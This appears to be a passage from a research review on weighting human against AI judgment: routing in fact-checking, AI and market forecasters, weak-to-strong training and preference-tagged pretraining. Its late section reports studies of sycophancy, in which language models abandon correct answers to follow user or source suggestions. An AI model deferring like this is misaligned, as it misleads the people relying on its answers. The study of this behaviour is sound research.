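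An AI can be good at finding a source but bad at drawing a conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues suggest that its search results may still be useful when its verdict is wrong. A rater who sees only a quotation has to decide whether it supports the sentence, while one who also sees a fluent explanation and a verdict can simply agree. In Einhorn's study, people supplied the observations and a formula drew the conclusion. Here people drew the conclusion from observations the AI supplied, which made sense because they were better at judging these 280 sentences.

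Other kinds of help did little to improve accuracy. Raters who saw search results without selected quotations had an accuracy of 68.7%. Another group saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from that of unaided raters. The researchers note that they had not trained the AI to argue both sides and that this group was shown twice as much text as any other, so this was a weak test of debate.

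The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit from quotations. The drop in accuracy on sentences that the AI got wrong was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The overall benefit of quotations had a p-value of 0.023 and was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons. If none of the nine kinds of help had an effect, and the comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would still appear about 19% of the time. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, raters with quotations scored 72.4% and unaided raters scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant. Raters still followed wrong verdicts when offered the bonus.

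### What changed with practice

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers ran the quotation version again with more raters. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. With these votes, the routing system's accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%, the best result in the study.

Only part of this increase came from the quotations. The new round was open to people who had taken part before, and raters were improving with practice. In a third round, individual unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first, and on 74.1% of the 280 sentences. Routing the 280 to a majority of unaided raters in that round gave 90.3% accuracy, and quotations raised this only to 90.5%. Experience may explain about half of the earlier improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

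The AI's full output had become harmful even on average. Experienced raters who saw its reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, about four points below those who worked unaided. A simple explanation is that as raters' own judgment improves, following the AI corrects fewer of their mistakes and changes more of their right answers to wrong ones. Unaided raters were right about 74% of the time, while the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

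Even after practice, the crowd's majority was still less accurate than the AI, with 85.8% of all the sentences right compared with the AI's 87.7%. It is unclear how much the majority had improved, because the paper gives its first-round accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another. The third round also used fewer ratings per sentence, which tends to make a majority vote less accurate.

Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target", and the same is true of any learned weight. A company that relied on first-round measurements of its raters would have underestimated them by the third round. Showing them the AI's verdicts after the first round, because this helped on most sentences, would later have made their judgments worse. The company would need to keep comparing unaided and assisted raters on sentences with known answers.

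### An answer key written by people

The study used the majority verdicts of three trained human fact-checkers as its correct answers. The researchers reviewed some of these verdicts and found them very accurate, but even a few errors could matter because people's advantage over the AI is based on so few sentences.

If the same web page misled both the trained fact-checkers and the crowd, but the AI got the sentence right, the answer key would wrongly mark the crowd correct and the AI incorrect. Correcting each such error would reduce the crowd's lead by two. In the first round, the crowd led by 30 sentences out of 280, so 15 such errors, or about 5% of the 280, would erase its lead. The AI contradicted itself most often from one run to the next on these 280 sentences, and the crowd also did worse on them than usual, so the trained fact-checkers probably found them harder too.

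The bias could also favor the AI, which had learned from fact-checks written by other skilled raters and might share mistakes with the people who wrote the answer key. To find out which effect is larger, several specialists could recheck the sentences on which the crowd and the AI disagreed, without being told who had said what. This problem affects the results with verdicts less, because raters were randomly assigned to groups that judged the same sentences. Errors in the key are therefore unlikely to explain why seeing a wrong verdict made raters match it more often.

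### Routing compared with stacking

Routing uses either the person's judgment or the model's in each case, while stacking combines both. With enough outcome labels to learn good weights, stacking can in principle do at least as well as routing, and it can even imitate it. In the neuroscience combiner, for example, a model with very low confidence contributes almost nothing, so the combiner follows the person, and when the model's confidence is very high, the combiner follows the model even if the person disagrees. Between these extremes, a combiner can follow a very confident person over a moderately confident model.

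In the fact-checking experiment, routing sent people fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to the crowd. The other 125 were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no person saw them. Even with a perfect crowd, this system could have been right on at most 93.5% of the sentences. The same problem arises with the 148 patients on whom the eight X-ray models agreed.

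Showing every sentence to the crowd would not necessarily have caught these mistakes. On the sentences the AI kept, it was right about 92% of the time and the crowd's majority about 82%, so following the crowd whenever it disagreed would have made the system less accurate. A combiner could help if it learned to recognize the strongest objections, such as when all the raters rejected a sentence that the AI had accepted. It could also improve decisions among the 280, because the AI's verdict might have been more reliable when the crowd split three to two, but routing did not use it.

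The main advantage of routing is that it saves raters' time, since people rate only the doubtful sentences. Showing them quotations reduces that saving. Raters who saw quotations completed about 15 sentences an hour, compared with 25 for the first unaided crowd, which raises the time for the 280 sentences from about 60 hours to about 100.

Routing also has fewer parameters to learn. Jain and colleagues had to choose only one, the confidence below which the crowd takes over. They chose it using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which can make a method look better than it is. This risk is limited here because every threshold in a fairly wide range beat the AI alone, and the best thresholds were similar with new ratings. But the researchers never tested the threshold on new sentences, and they acknowledge not knowing how well it would carry over.

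A company could combine the two methods by sending people all the doubtful cases and a random sample of the confident ones. The sample would show how often the model is confidently wrong and whether people notice. If they do, the company could train a combiner on the same cases.

### Leaving the final decision to a person

Stacking and routing use a rule to decide whose judgment prevails. A common alternative is to show a person the AI's advice and let her make the final decision. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments on people working with AI. As Jain and colleagues summarize it, these teams often do worse than the better partner would alone. Gains are more likely when people are better than the AI at the task, or when the AI handles only part of it. When the AI is better, people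 find it harder to add anything.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* describes a second experiment on skin cancer, in which 12 German dermatologists tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. They were right 65.0% of the time on their own and 73.6% of the time with the help of a neural network. The network alone was right 81.9% of the time. The advice made the dermatologists more accurate, but they would have gained about eight more percentage points by copying the network's answer every time.

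In the study by Hekler and colleagues, the dermatologists were even further behind their network, yet the combination was slightly more accurate than the network alone. The tasks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but the way the judgments were combined probably explains much of the contrast. A combiner trained on enough cases can learn to give the dermatologists little weight and to depart from the network only where doing so has improved accuracy before. A dermatologist with the final say has to judge, each time she disagrees with the network, whether she is right. People tend to rely on their own judgment too much in some cases and too little in others, as the sales forecasters did when they averaged their predictions with an algorithm's.

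This is hard to fix by giving people more information about the AI. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which numerical confidence scores and explanations did not reliably help people decide when to trust an AI, and sometimes made them trust it too much. Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce blind agreement. It also produces an independent judgment that a combiner can use even if the person later changes their answer.

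The fact-checking study allows a more direct comparison because it tests different rules for who makes the final decision, using the same AI and the same sentences. When raters made the final decision on every sentence, seeing the AI's output made them more accurate, but they never matched the AI alone. When they decided only the sentences where the AI was least sure, the combined system was more accurate than the AI alone, whether or not the raters had AI assistance.

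## What happens to the weight on human forecasts as AI forecasters catch up?

In several of the experiments so far, the answer key was itself a human judgment. In forecasting, the label is what actually happened, such as whether a company shipped its product by December, so it doesn't depend on either the human forecast or the AI's. People also state their forecasts as probabilities, which a combiner can use directly. In about two years, AI forecasters have gone from clearly worse than the best people to roughly equal, so the best weight on human forecasts should have changed a good deal.

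The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Even an ideal forecaster rarely gets close to zero. If events of some kind happen 80% of the time, the best forecast is 80%, and its average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16.

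### An AI forecaster and a prediction market

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model search the news separately, and each estimates a probability. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among them, runs more searches to settle them, and replaces the average forecast with its own if it is confident in the revision. A last step moves the result away from 50%, such as from 70% to about 81%. This helps because language models hedge, often giving 60% where 85% would be right. The researchers suspect that the hedging comes from training on human feedback, which would make it a side effect of using human judgment as a training target.

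The human forecasts came from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event occurs. A price of 36 cents then implies a 36% chance. The researchers took a weighted average of the market price and the AI's forecast, choosing non-negative weights that added up to 1 and gave the lowest Brier score. To score the combination fairly, they predicted each question with weights learned from the other questions.

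| | 1,610 harder questions | 76 easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| AI's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Combination's Brier score | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the market (95% interval) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) |

On the harder questions, the AI was less accurate than the market, but combining the two forecasts still improved on the market alone. The formula for the best weight implies that the AI's errors and the market's had a correlation of about 0.81. Much of that correlation comes from the events themselves, since if both forecast 70% and the event doesn't happen, both miss by 0.7, whatever their reasons. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the AI and the traders reasoned alike. The weights are less certain than 1,610 questions would suggest, because the set consists of 322 events, each forecast on five dates.

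On the easier questions, the AI was more accurate than the market, and adding the market price made its forecasts slightly worse. But the AI had probably seen the market price already, so this is weak evidence that a good enough AI makes human forecasts redundant.

### A price the AI had already seen

Alur and colleagues also ran their system on the 76 easier questions with and without the market price. It scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it. The AI also scored 0.075 in the weighting experiment, so those forecasts almost certainly came from the version given the price. If so, the regression measured what the price could add to a forecast that already reflected it. That could be close to nothing even if the price had helped the AI a great deal.

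To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the AI's forecasts without the price had the same error correlation with the market as on the harder questions, 0.81. The best weight on the market would then have been about a third, and the combination would have scored about 0.081. The same traders, with the same information, would have received more than twice the weight. The AI scored better than 0.081 when it had the price, so it may have made better use of the price than a fixed weight could, perhaps by relying on it more for some questions than others.

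The interval around the weight of 0.14 is also very wide. With 76 questions, the data are consistent with a market that adds nothing and with one that deserves more than half the weight. The interval stops at zero because the researchers did not allow negative weights, so the result can't show whether moving the AI's forecast away from the price would have been better. The researchers also don't say whether the AI saw prices on the 1,610 harder questions, so the two columns of the table may not be comparable.

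In August 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test on markets that were still open, and kept the two forecasts separate by blocking the system's access to prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference too small to be sure which was better. Using open markets also rules out leaks, because a search can't reveal an outcome that hasn't happened yet. In tests on past events it can, and one search restricted to July 2024 returned a stock price from July 2025. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked information in this way, but correcting for it changed their scores by less than 1%.

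### Showing a model the human forecast, or averaging

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using a human forecast. The questions came from a 925-person tournament held on the forecasting platform Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 2 first forecast 31 yes-or-no questions on their own. The researchers then told each model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its answer if appropriate. The prompt warned against giving the crowd's forecast too little or too much weight.

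Showing the models the human median improved GPT-4's Brier score from 0.17 to about 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to about 0.15, which the researchers calculated as improvements of 17% and 28%. Both models appropriately changed their forecasts more when they started further from the median, but averaging each model's original forecast with the median gave a better score of 0.12.

The result is weaker than its p-values of 0.011 and 0.001 suggest, because the researchers ran each model three times on every question and treated the 93 pairs of forecasts as independent. They also compared the average only with the models' revised forecasts, not with the human median alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models added anything to the crowd's forecast. It does show that a model given a useful human forecast can fail to make full use of it.

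With its news search turned off, the Bridgewater system also did worse than the market price it was shown. Seeing the price improved its score on the 76 easier questions from 0.116 to 0.103, but copying the price would have scored 0.096. With the search on, the system improved on the price, presumably because it had its own evidence to weigh against the market's.

### Analysts' forecasts as features

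*Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) used stock analysts' earnings forecasts as inputs to a model that predicted firms' earnings. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its other inputs included accounting data and economic indicators. The analysts were too optimistic on average, especially about earnings further in the future. Because the model was trained on actual earnings, it could correct for this optimism and still use what the analysts knew about each firm.

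Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that predicted stock returns better than most human analysts. Adding the human forecasts to its inputs still improved its predictions and made extreme errors much rarer. People outperformed the AI where knowledge of the particular firm mattered most, such as when the firm was in financial distress or had mostly intangible assets. We would expect this pattern if the analysts contributed private information.

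### Parity with superforecasters

*Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from databases, such as those of economic statistics. In January 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, projected that the AI systems would catch up in November.

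In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the newest AI systems answered. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

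Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure and without the teamwork that tends to make them more accurate. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but these objections are reasonable.

Metaculus runs a fairer race, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of bots answer the same questions at about the same time. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Each team's forecast combines those of its members, and the bots' score on a question is

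100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it).

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, which is like giving 65% to outcomes that the professionals gave 80%. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, they averaged −1.25, which is like giving 79% instead of 80%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 tournament, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer.

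### Parity with the help of human forecasts

An AI that reaches parity on ForecastBench may still rely on human forecasts, because the benchmark supplies the market price with each market question. Cassi's system compares its own forecast with the price, and if they differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01, more than half of its gap with superforecasters at the time.

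Some models do little more than repeat the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. But the superforecasters saw prices too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, also calculated how well a forecaster would do by copying the market price. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models typically score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. This comparison puts the forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one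 they saw. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median showed clear signs of beating the market, and neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests.

### What parity implies for the weight

As an AI catches up with people, the best weight on the human forecast falls to one half, and it keeps falling if the AI becomes more accurate than people. At equal accuracy, the formula for the best weight gives each forecast one half for any error correlation below 1. The table shows this for a human Brier score of 0.110 and an error correlation of 0.8, which is close to the correlation between the AI's and the market's errors on the harder questions.

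| AI's Brier score | Best weight on people | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.130 | 0.71 | 0.106 |
| 0.110 | 0.50 | 0.099 |
| 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.087 |
| 0.070 | 0.00 | 0.070 |

Combining the human and AI forecasts improves most on the better of the two when they are equally accurate, lowering the score by 10%. Combining is also easiest then, because a simple average works best and nobody has to estimate a weight. Once the AI's score reaches 0.090, a simple average barely beats the AI alone, and if the AI improves further, the average does worse than the AI. Equal weights also hurt accuracy when Metaculus combined bots in the summer. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the best ten scored −0.26.

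The more correlated human and AI errors are, the less the AI has to improve after parity before the best weight on human forecasts is zero. At a correlation of 0.8, the AI's score has to fall to about 0.070. At 0.95, it only has to fall to 0.099. Starting from the same market price tends to make human and AI errors more alike, so even a small AI lead could leave people with no positive weight. People who work without seeing the price might be less accurate but more useful as an input. Correlation also affects how much an AI system adds to a group of other AI systems. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to groups of models because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'.

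### What people add to the market price

None of these studies measured the best weight on human forecasts alongside an AI at least as accurate as people. The closest evidence is on how much superforecasters add to the market price. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) predicted ForecastBench outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a forecast together. Adding an individual superforecaster's forecast increased the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.09 on average, which is like raising that probability from 60% to 66%. Adding an AI model's forecast increased it by about 0.001, equivalent to going from 60% to 60.1%, and models from 2026 did no better than those from 2024.

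The human figure comes from only 23 superforecasters and 56 questions in a single round in July 2024. On those questions, the superforecasters' advantage over the AI models of the time was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so its size is very uncertain. Analyses of this round also disagree on basic figures. Their Brier scores for the market price range from 0.069 to 0.131, partly because they include different questions. Vaticinus Research also develops its own forecasting systems.

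When the group combined superforecasters' forecasts with the price in a regression, the forecasts had a clearly positive weight, while the weight on the price was indistinguishable from zero. The superforecasters had seen the price, so their forecasts presumably already contained most of its information. The pattern was the same for the Bridgewater AI that had seen the price. A small weight on the price doesn't mean that the traders knew nothing useful in either case.

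Differences in the questions and the AI may explain why Vaticinus Research found that AI models add almost nothing to the price, while the Bridgewater system received a weight of 0.33. Most of the models that Vaticinus Research tested were ForecastBench's baselines, which, unlike the Bridgewater system, do not run their own searches. Systems from outside teams, many of which do their own research, added about 0.004 on average, but almost nothing when their best round is excluded.

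ForecastBench's current leaders can't be used to measure the superforecasters' weight, because the two groups have answered no questions in common. But Alur and colleagues ran their AI system on the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024. On 498 of them, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111, which is practically equal. The researchers calculated a weight for the market price but not for the superforecasters. If the questions were independent and the correlation between the AI's errors and the superforecasters' errors was about 0.8, 498 questions would be enough to estimate the superforecasters' weight to within about 0.13.

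Metaculus could do the same for its professionals and bots, but it needs more data. The spring comparison had 63 yes-or-no questions, which would leave an uncertainty of almost 0.4 in either direction. The professionals did better on 64% of all the questions that spring, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Each side may have known things the other did not, in which case combining their forecasts would help. Or the professionals may only have been more confident, which wins slightly on most questions and loses heavily on surprises. Fitting a combiner on several seasons of forecasts, after correcting each side's calibration, would help tell these explanations apart.

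## Does a human judgment survive when it enters as context or as a prior?

In the forecasting studies, a combiner could learn from past outcomes how much weight to give human judgments. A judgment in a prompt has no set weight, and a prior's weight normally shrinks as data come in. Either way, the human signal can disappear, or the judgment can override better information.

### Weak labels as examples

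In the weak-to-strong experiments, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels picked up some of its teacher's mistakes. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, have the strong model rewrite the labels before it trains on them. In one test, they tried to teach a strong model to answer like a pirate. The weak teacher, Falcon 7B, got the style right but sometimes got facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne, in pirate talk. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the same question along with several of the weak model's answers to other questions. GPT-3.5 kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. Finally, they fine-tuned the strong model on rewritten answers like this one.

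Their theory treats the strong model as a mixture of *latent concepts*, unobserved ways of answering such as "ordinary assistant" or "pirate". For a question x,

P(answer | x, examples) = Σ P(answer | x, k) × P(k | x, examples),

where the sum runs over the concepts k. The examples affect only the second factor, which says how likely each concept is. The first factor contains the strong model's own knowledge. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of the pirate concept, and each example is ten times as likely to come from a pirate as from an ordinary assistant. After two examples the odds are about even, and after four they are about 100 to 1 for the pirate. Factual mistakes in the examples slow this down, but in the theory the weight on the wrong concepts still shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

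Direct training doesn't separate style from facts in this way. Somerstep and colleagues analyze a simplified version in which the weak labels pull on the model and a penalty of strength η holds it near its starting point. The trained model ends up as a weighted average of the two, and its squared error is at least

[1/(1 + η)]² × (teacher's bias)² + [η/(1 + η)]² × (original model's bias)².

The teacher's bias here is its wrong facts, and the original model's bias is its wrong style. A small η passes on most of the teacher's wrong facts, while a large η leaves the right style mostly unlearned. More labels don't help, and the two biases can't cancel because the theory's assumptions rule out biases that point in opposite directions.

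The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini with several methods and had GPT-4o score its answers to 100 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows the results averaged over four weak teachers.

| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels rewritten by the strong model | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Chain in which each model teaches a stronger one | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Weak labels mixed with the strong model's own answers | 6.9 | 3.8 |

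The last row shows a substitute for the confidence loss, which the researchers could not apply directly because they lacked access to the model's weights. Rewriting was the only method that scored well on both measures, although on a second set of questions it transferred less of the style than the chain did. In math, training GPT-3.5 on weak answers often made it worse, while training it on rewritten answers improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from rewritten answers.

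This method keeps the teacher's information about what kind of answer to give but loses its opinion about each particular question. That loss is fine when the opinion is wrong. But if a fact-checker knows that one sentence cites a retracted study, the prompt doesn't include her rating of it, because the examples come from other sentences. A variant of the method gives the model the weak label for the question at hand and asks for a correction. That could preserve what she knows, provided the model doesn't replace her correct label with a wrong one.

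*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, proves that even within the theory, rewriting labels also leaves an error that more training data won't remove. The model has to infer the intended concept from imperfect examples, and it usually keeps some weight on the wrong concepts. If a tenth of the weight stays on "ordinary assistant", about a tenth of the rewritten labels will have the wrong style, however many the model writes.

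The researchers also describe a procedure that does converge to the right answer. It identifies the concepts in the strong model's output, uses the weak labels to infer the intended concept, and trains only on the strong model's version of that concept. In the pirate task, they grouped the strong model's answers into clusters and kept the cluster most like the weak labels. The trained model learned the style without losing accuracy. But this works only if the strong model already produces the desired kind of answer and someone can pick out the cluster containing it. They call the procedure idealized and doubt that it would be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

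### Weak models as critics

A critique is about one particular answer, so it can carry information that general examples can't. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't have to know the solution to point out, for example, that the answer overlooks a condition.

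| Task | One attempt: alone | One attempt: with critic | Any of 16 attempts: alone | Any of 16 attempts: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition math | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

In the math test, the critic solved only 40% of the problems on its own, and the improvement is small, at two problems out of 60 on a single attempt. The last two columns count a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right, so they measure what the model could achieve if something else picked the correct answer.

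The experiment has no comparison in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique, so some of the gain may come from simply having a second try. The researchers also tested bad critiques. They used the answer key to find critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, then reused them on other attempts at the same question. On the instruction-following task, the model with these critiques still succeeded within 16 attempts 88.0% of the time, compared with 77.8% alone, so most of the benefit on that task probably came from revising itself. On the science questions, the bad critiques wiped out the gain, so the content of the critiques mattered more there.

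Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The model learned to reproduce the word probabilities it had given with the critique when the critique was no longer there. Average accuracy on instruction following rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but finished at 39.3%, so the lasting gain there may be close to zero.

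The method is intended for tasks where reliable labels may not exist, but its filter needs correct answers. Those answers, not the weak model, determine which critiques the strong model learns from. The filter protects the strong model from bad advice, but it leaves open what to do when nobody can check the revised answer.

### Text tagged with preference scores

Judgments can also become context while a model is learning to write. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored passages of training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each. A small language model learned to predict the text that follows each marker, and the researchers supplied the "good" marker when they used the model. The model still learned from the bad text, but as text labeled bad. The method reduced undesirable output, such as toxic language, by up to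 a factor of ten, with little loss of other abilities. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. The scores came from automatic tools standing in for people, so the experiment tests the training method more than it tests human judgment.

For a model that learns the tagged data perfectly,

P(text | good) = P(text) × P(good | text) / P(good).

If half of all text is tagged "good", asking a model for good text can at most double the probability of any particular passage. Training a model to maximize a score has no such limit unless developers add one, and it can push the model toward rare passages that the scorer wrongly rates highly. But the tag can't correct a scorer's systematic errors. If the scorer regularly tags polite insults as good, a model asked for good text will produce them at least as often as before. People can change which tag they ask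 for without retraining the model, but they can't use the tag to make a distinction the scorer missed.

Several developers have since used similar tags. Google marked the toxicity of a small fraction of the pretraining text for its PaLM 2 model. Nvidia's SteerLM method lets users set the levels of qualities such as helpfulness and humor. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tagged harmful passages and used the tag to steer the model away from them. Their models complied with far fewer harmful requests, but they had also filtered and rewritten the training data, so the tags account for only part of the improvement.

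### How far should an opinion move a model?

If a user tells a chatbot that she thinks the answer is B, her opinion is evidence, and the chatbot can reasonably adjust its answer somewhat. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to go along with users more than the evidence justifies. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that on factual questions, sycophancy is mostly ordinary updating with too much weight on the user's opinion. People often explain it instead as a bid for approval.

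In one experiment, four recent models were given multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly, with an added claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models often switched to the wrong answer whatever the source of the claim, and more often when the source was an expert or a reference work than when it was the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference. This is good evidence that they were not adjusting their answers to please a particular reader, though training on people's approval could still have created the habit of deferring to such claims.

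Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. On half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user suggested the correct answer. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore much harder both to mislead and to correct.

A model can lose accuracy by deferring to a less accurate user. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a user on 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the model is right in about four out of five of those disagreements. If the model gave in on 78% of these disagreements, regardless of who was right, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 74%, while giving in on 21% would lower it to 86%.

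To say exactly how far an opinion *should* move a model, we need to know how reliable the source is. Take a question with four options and a source that is right with probability r and otherwise equally likely to name any of the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the source's suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r).

On a question with four options, a suggestion from a source that is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 7, so an option the model had given a 10% chance should rise to 44%. A source that is right 25% of the time is no more accurate than guessing, so its suggestion should have no effect. If the source is right less often than that, its suggestion should make the option less likely.

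Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared small reasoning models with this standard. Two of the models gave more weight to a suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was right 25% of the time, or never. In another test, suggestions from "my dog" moved the models about as much as suggestions from "my friend", while a professor's moved them more. On average, a given source multiplied the odds by about the same factor whether the model had first thought the answer likely or unlikely. This is roughly the form that Bayes' rule requires, but the factor was the wrong size. These models have only two or three billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

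A model can also give its own knowledge too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, represent this by raising the model's initial odds to a power before combining them with new evidence. A Bayesian would use a power of 1. In arithmetic problems, where the evidence might be a faulty calculator's result, they measured powers between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models. Suppose a model's initial odds are 9 to 1 for its own answer, and evidence worth 3 to 1 favors another. The odds should fall to 3 to 1, still favoring its own answer. With a power of 0.4, the initial odds count as only 2.4 to 1, so the model switches to the other answer.

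Discounting like this does the most damage to the strongest models. Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence could help weaker models and harm stronger ones. Asking a model to check the evidence first may not help. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

Models seem to overweight advice mainly when it disagrees with them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared changes in a model's confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian when the model could not see its own first answer. Opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice 1.095 times as far. A person who disagrees with a more accurate model may have the information it lacks but is more often wrong, so the weight given to human judgment matters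 most when the two disagree.

Where no correct answer is available, researchers can still check whether a model is consistent with itself. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome before and after some evidence, and for how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these they calculated what each model should believe after seeing the evidence. They then added someone's opinion to the prompt. With GPT-4o-mini, a user's opinion shifted the probability by the equivalent of going from 50% to 60%, and a third party's opinion produced about four fifths of that shift. Opinions increased the model's error when it had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced it when it had underreacted. Atwell and colleagues sensibly decline to call the reduction in error an improvement in reasoning. However, their calculation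 treats the opinion as carrying no information, so a model that rightly deferred to a well-informed user would look irrational.

Developers have had trouble removing excess deference while keeping the useful kind. Shapira and colleagues found that prompts warning models against sycophancy also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. In two smaller models, they deleted 1,000 of the billions of weights, choosing the weights using only examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections. Atwell and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a small Llama model on its own most consistent answers. The gap between a user's influence and a third party's fell by about 90%, but third parties' influence rose from almost nothing to more than half of the user's original influence.

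So a prompt is a poor way to set how much weight a model gives a human judgment, as it was when researchers showed models the human median forecast. A company with outcome labels can learn the weight from them instead. Without labels, it can still measure how often its model follows good and bad advice on test questions with known answers.

### Counting one opinion several times

Even a model that gives each opinion the right weight can make a mistake by counting the same opinion more than once. Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and a rater who is right 75% of the time calls it true. Her rating raises the odds to 3 to 1. If two web pages repeat her verdict and the model treats all three as independent, it will calculate odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%, when the right figure is still 75%.

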